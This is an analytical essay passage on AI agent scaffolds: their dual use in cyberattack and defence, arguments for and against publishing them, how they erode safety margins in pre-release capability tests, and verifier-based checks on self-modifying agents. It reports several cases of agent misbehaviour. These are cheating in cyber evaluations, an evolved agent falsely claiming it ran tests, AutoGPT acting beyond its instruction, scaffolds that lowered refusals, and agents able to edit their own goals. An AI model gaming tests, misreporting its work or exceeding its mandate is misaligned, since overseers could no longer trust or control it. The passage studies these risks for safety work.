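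The verifier argument applies to much of this work. A maintainer can confirm a flaw as easily as an attacker can, and can reset a private copy of the system as often as needed. A repair requires checking both that the flaw is gone and that the software still works, but both checks can be automated. The coding searches by Yu and colleagues scored scaffolds this way, and their gains carried over to unfamiliar kinds of vulnerability. This is direct evidence that a search can improve a defensive skill, though the skill tested was writing secure code, not protecting a network under attack.

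Defense as a whole is harder to verify than attack, because one successful intrusion proves that an attack works, while a system that has withstood many attempts may still be unsafe. A defensive agent can also do damage by shutting down a service that people need. According to Martin, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can and expects automated defenses to struggle to keep pace.

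A repair also protects only the organizations that install it. A scaffold that finds flaws twice as fast could make a software company's own systems safer but leave its slower customers more exposed, if attackers have the same scaffold and attack before those customers install the update.

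## Whether to share better scaffolds, and how risk assessments should allow for them

Attackers and defenders can use the same scaffold, so anyone who finds a better one has to decide whether to publish it. A company that trains a model has a related problem, because it tests the model before release but other people may build better scaffolds afterwards.

### The overhang argument

The best-known case for openness is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended publishing test results for agents, along with small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from those results. He thought faster progress on scaffolded agents was neutral for safety, or maybe good.

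The argument starts with spending in 2023, when companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and scaffolds matter a lot, there would be an overhang, a stock of cheap improvements that nobody had made yet. As models got stronger and agents more profitable, people would make these improvements quickly, and capability could jump. Making them early would make later progress more gradual.

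Christiano guessed that using better agents to speed up AI by one day now would slow it by half a day later, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. A later day is also worth more than a day now, because researchers will be able to study dangerous systems directly and governments tend to respond to what AI can already do. Christiano valued a later day of technical safety work at about two days of it now, and in many cases much more.

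Suppose each day lost now returns r days later, and each later day is worth v present days. The net benefit is then rv − 1 present days. Christiano's central figures give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, which is break-even. If v stays at 2, an r of 0.9 gives a gain of 0.8 days and an r of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.6 days. Whether there is a gain or a loss therefore depends on guesses for r and v, and Christiano was hesitant to recommend deliberately speeding up agents for the sake of safety.

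The first premise is weaker than it was in 2023, because companies and volunteers now put a lot of work into coding agents. Waiting for the next model has also often worked better than improving the scaffold. METR found no clear advantage for commercial scaffolds over its own general ones. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra with a simple scaffold nearly matched what earlier models had achieved with elaborate ones. If a new model soon makes a scaffold redundant, publishing the scaffold does little to reduce overhang, but it also does little lasting harm.

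The same games suggest that an overhang can exist for a while. Claude Opus 5 did far better in scaffolds developed with human guidance than in the ones it built for itself. GPT-6 Astra's much higher scores would have startled someone who knew only Opus 5's scores in its own scaffolds, but knowing its scores in the human-guided ones too would have lessened the surprise. Publishing the scores is enough to provide this benefit, even if the code stays private.

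Christiano's case is strongest for information of this kind. Developers and governments are less likely to take precautions if they underestimate what AI can do, while the people building agents usually know what it can do already. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. A researcher could therefore report that a new scaffold doubles an agent's success at breaking into networks, but keep the scaffold private.

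### Whether readable code makes agents safer

Christiano also argued that scaffolds make agents easier to inspect. A scaffold divides work into steps that people can understand, and the model passes its results between those steps in ordinary language. People can't read the same skill in a model's weights. Of two equally capable agents, the one with the weaker model and the better scaffold should therefore be safer.

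One reply to the post objected that developers would increasingly train agents on whole tasks, which would move planning into the model and make that planning harder to audit. Christiano answered that models were doing useful work mainly by imitating human steps in text, and he expected training on whole tasks to make at most a marginal difference. The objection has proved more accurate, since reasoning models learned to do much of what earlier scaffolds did, although they still write out a lot of their reasoning. Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, but by July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

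Readable code helps reviewers. A reviewer would easily recognize the 503-line program that solved household tasks without calling the model as a shortcut. But a reviewer could easily have approved the workflow in which Shao and colleagues found that refusals fell sharply, because its effect depended on which answers the model tended to choose.

Fowler (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs less obvious concerns*, raises a more general version of this worry, that text inside an agent can look clear to a person but affect the model differently. Fowler cites "glitch tokens", odd strings that made some GPT-3 models behave unpredictably, and speculates that a prompt full of references to Renaissance Italy might make an agent behave like a Machiavellian. Fowler spent a few hours looking for a prompt with such a hidden effect and found none that a casual reader would miss, so this remains speculation.

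Ordinary ambiguity in instructions is a more practical problem. Fowler recounts a user's claim that AutoGPT, an early agent, was asked to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes and went on to try to report them to the UK tax authority. Few people would have predicted this from the instruction, even though anyone could read it.

Automated search also produces a lot of code, and reading it doesn't always show why a scaffold works. One example is Hu and colleagues' winning scaffold, which scrambled its own feedback. People can read scaffold code more easily than model weights, but this advantage is much smaller if nobody has time to read the code or if the code's effect depends on how the model responds.

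### Reasons to hold a scaffold back

Researchers can't recall a scaffold once others have copied it, which favors delaying publication when the risk is uncertain. Security testers, for example, can't take back the agent frameworks they published, even though attackers now use them.

Fowler worries about the effects of many programmers copying and modifying each other's scaffolds. Even if some programmers care about safety, they will tend to copy the scaffolds that seem capable or profitable. Over many generations, the scaffolds that people copy will survive, whatever the reason for copying them. An agent that slightly exaggerated its performance in reports could spread this way without anyone intending it. The process works like a scaffold search with popularity as the score. Fowler gives no example of this happening, but the Darwin Gödel Machine did produce an agent that misreported its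 work, claiming to have run tests that it had never run.

A scaffold's separate parts also make it easier for an agent to change itself. If an agent's goal is stored in a labeled file, people can monitor it, but the agent can also find and edit it. Changing the goal by retraining the model's weights would be much harder. Fowler adds that improvements to one part can spread quickly among developers around the world. Fowler calls the whole argument speculative, and it assumes that scaffolded models could plausibly lead to general intelligence.

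Publishing can also attract investment by showing that agents work better than people thought. Christiano expected this effect to be small because many companies were already moving as fast as they could.

The main reply to these concerns is that secrecy may achieve very little. According to a comment on Fowler's post, many people who thought of scaffolding before it became popular kept quiet to avoid helping AI progress, but others soon thought of it anyway. Christiano notes that prompting a model to reason step by step appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Scaffold search makes rediscovery easier because anyone can rerun a published method, which costs a few hundred dollars if the tasks are short.

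Another reply to Christiano therefore suggests asking what people would have built anyway. Testing a dangerous kind of agent in a controlled setting seems clearly good if someone is about to release one. Building a better version that nobody else would have tried is much harder to justify. It is often uncertain what others would have built, and the reply warns that companies can talk themselves into building something because each expects the others to.

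Withholding a scaffold makes the most sense if it was expensive to find, helps with a dangerous skill and works with many models. Few scaffolds found by search clearly work with many models, since many help one model and hinder another. A scaffold tuned to one model may be nearly useless a year later, so the effects of publishing it don't last as long as those of publishing weights. General attack frameworks are more worrying because they don't depend on one model.

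### What a test before release can promise

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, pointed out in a call for research proposals that many plans for governing AI depend on accurate capability tests. In an if-then commitment, for example, a company promises to add specific protections if a model reaches a given level of capability. If the test uses a poor scaffold, the company may not notice when the model reaches that level.

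A low score shows only that the model failed with the tested scaffold and budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR therefore treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. Wei and colleagues argue that attackers can improve an agent after release with few resources, which would make a fixed risk assessment even less reliable.

Anthropic has tried to deal with this through its safety policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Such frameworks have since become a foundation for regulation, including laws in California and New York and the EU AI Act.

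The early policy included a "6x scaling buffer", which meant roughly that the tests should give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective training compute to reach a dangerous level. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

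The review also found that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low. But repeated attempts alone can raise a score considerably, as they did on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic began tracking such gaps and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush.

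An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This required a safety margin but didn't specify its size. The margin became harder to defend as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

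Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, states that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument for safety instead. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the developer's products or steal the model's weights. The policy's recommendations are for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet this one, but won't commit to following all of them unilaterally.

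An argument of this kind has to allow for later scaffolds, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model in any scaffold, and so can many paying customers. It can draw on evidence besides test scores, such as how hard the safeguards are to get around and how fast the company responds to misuse. Such an argument is more realistic than a sixfold buffer that nobody can measure, but harder for outsiders to check. The policy provides for published risk reports, which Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review.

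Cost also matters because one of the policy's thresholds is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Scaffolds with similar success rates can differ greatly in cost, so a cheaper one could make a model meet this threshold without making it more skilled.

### How one scaffold can use up a margin

The sixfold buffer can be compared with Davidson and colleagues' estimates of compute-equivalent gains. A scaffold with a gain of 5 would use up most of the buffer, leaving room for only a 1.2-fold increase in training compute (6/5). A gain of 20 would be more than three times the buffer. If ten times the compute adds 10 points on a benchmark, the buffer corresponds to 10 × log₁₀ 6, or about 7.8 points. Many scaffold gains reported on ordinary benchmarks are larger.

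A margin in percentage points can disappear just as easily. Suppose a developer decides to add protections once an agent can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. It tests a model in a ReAct loop and measures 35%, which leaves a margin of 15 points. If the test has 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about nine points either way, so the true score could be 44%, which would leave only six points for later improvement.

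Starace's experiment gives an idea of how much a scaffold could add. It compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One was a ReAct loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before acting. Five models each attempted every question up to three times in each scaffold.

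These are the gaps between the best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions for two of the models, and the result of adding each gap to the developer's 35%.

| Model and way of counting | Gap between scaffolds | Developer's score after adding the gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, counting software errors as failures | 14 points | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, leaving out runs affected by a software fault | 28 points | 63% |

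The margin is large enough for GPT-5.5. For Opus, it is either barely large enough or far too small, depending on how the tester counts runs spoiled by a fault in the testing software. The results went against Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. A developer therefore can't assume that a margin that was safe for one model will be safe for its successor.

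Developers shouldn't treat the 28 points as a standard allowance. GAIA doesn't test dangerous skills, and the ReAct scaffold had somewhat different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. If the developer had tested with the best of the three scaffolds, its results would already have included this gain. Starting with a good scaffold therefore reduces the margin a developer needs, as does giving the agent several attempts.

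A developer could also run its own scaffold search before release and see how far the score rises. The result would be a lower bound, since outsiders have more time and can use better meta agents later. The developer could therefore publish the scaffold's score with the search budget and date, and commit to testing again when a public scaffold beats that score by a set amount. It could then tighten safeguards on its own servers. If the model's weights are public, the developer can only warn people after retesting, so the safety margin at release has to be larger.

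### Checking each change before it loads

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold can change after every test. One way to limit this is to check each change against fixed rules before the agent can use it. The idea comes from eBPF, which lets people add small programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. As *Agent-Warden* (2026) explains, a verifier analyzes each program before it loads and rejects any program that it can't confirm has, for example, bounded control flow and only valid memory access.

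Wang and Akella (2026), in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, apply this idea to scaffolds. Their system, ext, lets an agent write policies for its own execution, such as when to compact a long history into a summary. Each policy loads only after a verifier proves that it satisfies the specified rules. Wang and Akella argue that an agent often knows more about its current task than the developers who chose a fixed setting. In their demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 builds a social media server with limited context, and the timing of the summaries determines whether the build finishes. They report only one run per setup, so the demonstration illustrates the idea but doesn't measure the benefit.

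For this to work, the agent must not be able to edit the rules. *Exo* (2026) divides the scaffold into a protected layer, which includes the execution history and the sandbox, and an editable layer, which includes prompts, tools and memory. The agent can rewrite anything in the editable layer, even its procedure for improving itself, but a separate guardian controls whether the new version runs. The division also makes it easier to distinguish kinds of change that Gertler and colleagues warn against lumping together as "self-improvement". A change to a search tool affects what the model sees, a change to a test affects how people judge the model's work, and a wider permission affects what the model can do.

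*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design from Amazon. When an agent starts, the system gives it a token for each kind of access it has, such as one folder or limited use of the network. Any tool that touches files, the network or other outside resources needs the right token. An agent that keeps reading every file in a folder to find unfinished work can write those steps as a program and add it to its own tools. The program has to declare which tokens it needs, and it can't get one that the agent doesn't already have, so the agent gains no new access. For the login bug, a new program could search every file in the project but couldn't post the site's passwords online unless the agent already had a suitable network token.

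Such a limit holds however many tools the agent writes, so a developer can promise more about what the agent can access than about how skilled it is. But Eisenach and colleagues note that the guarantee for new programs covers only the components a program names directly and assumes that other parts of the system are correct. Their build process prevents forged tokens, but they haven't proved that it always will.

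Verifiers can also accept unsafe programs and reject correct ones. *Keel* (2026) cites several papers on finding or fixing errors in the eBPF verifier. Jia (2025), in a dissertation on kernel extensions, reports that the verifier often rejects correct programs. A scaffold search with a similar verifier would lose some useful edits, and developers would be tempted to loosen the verifier's rules.

More fundamentally, a program can check only what someone has stated as a rule. It is easy to state a rule against access outside a folder, but harder to state one against making the model more willing to help criminals, because that effect depends on the model. Shao and colleagues' workflow needed no new permissions, and neither did the notes that made agents less likely to refuse, so both could pass an access check. Checking each update separately would also miss the case in which two updates, each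 harmless alone, together gave Bob access to the wrong account, so the rule would have to be checked against the whole scaffold after each change.

Rule-checking therefore reduces the damage an agent can do more than its willingness to do it. This helps a company running an agent on its own systems, but it doesn't restrain an attacker, who can run the same model in a scaffold without the verifier.
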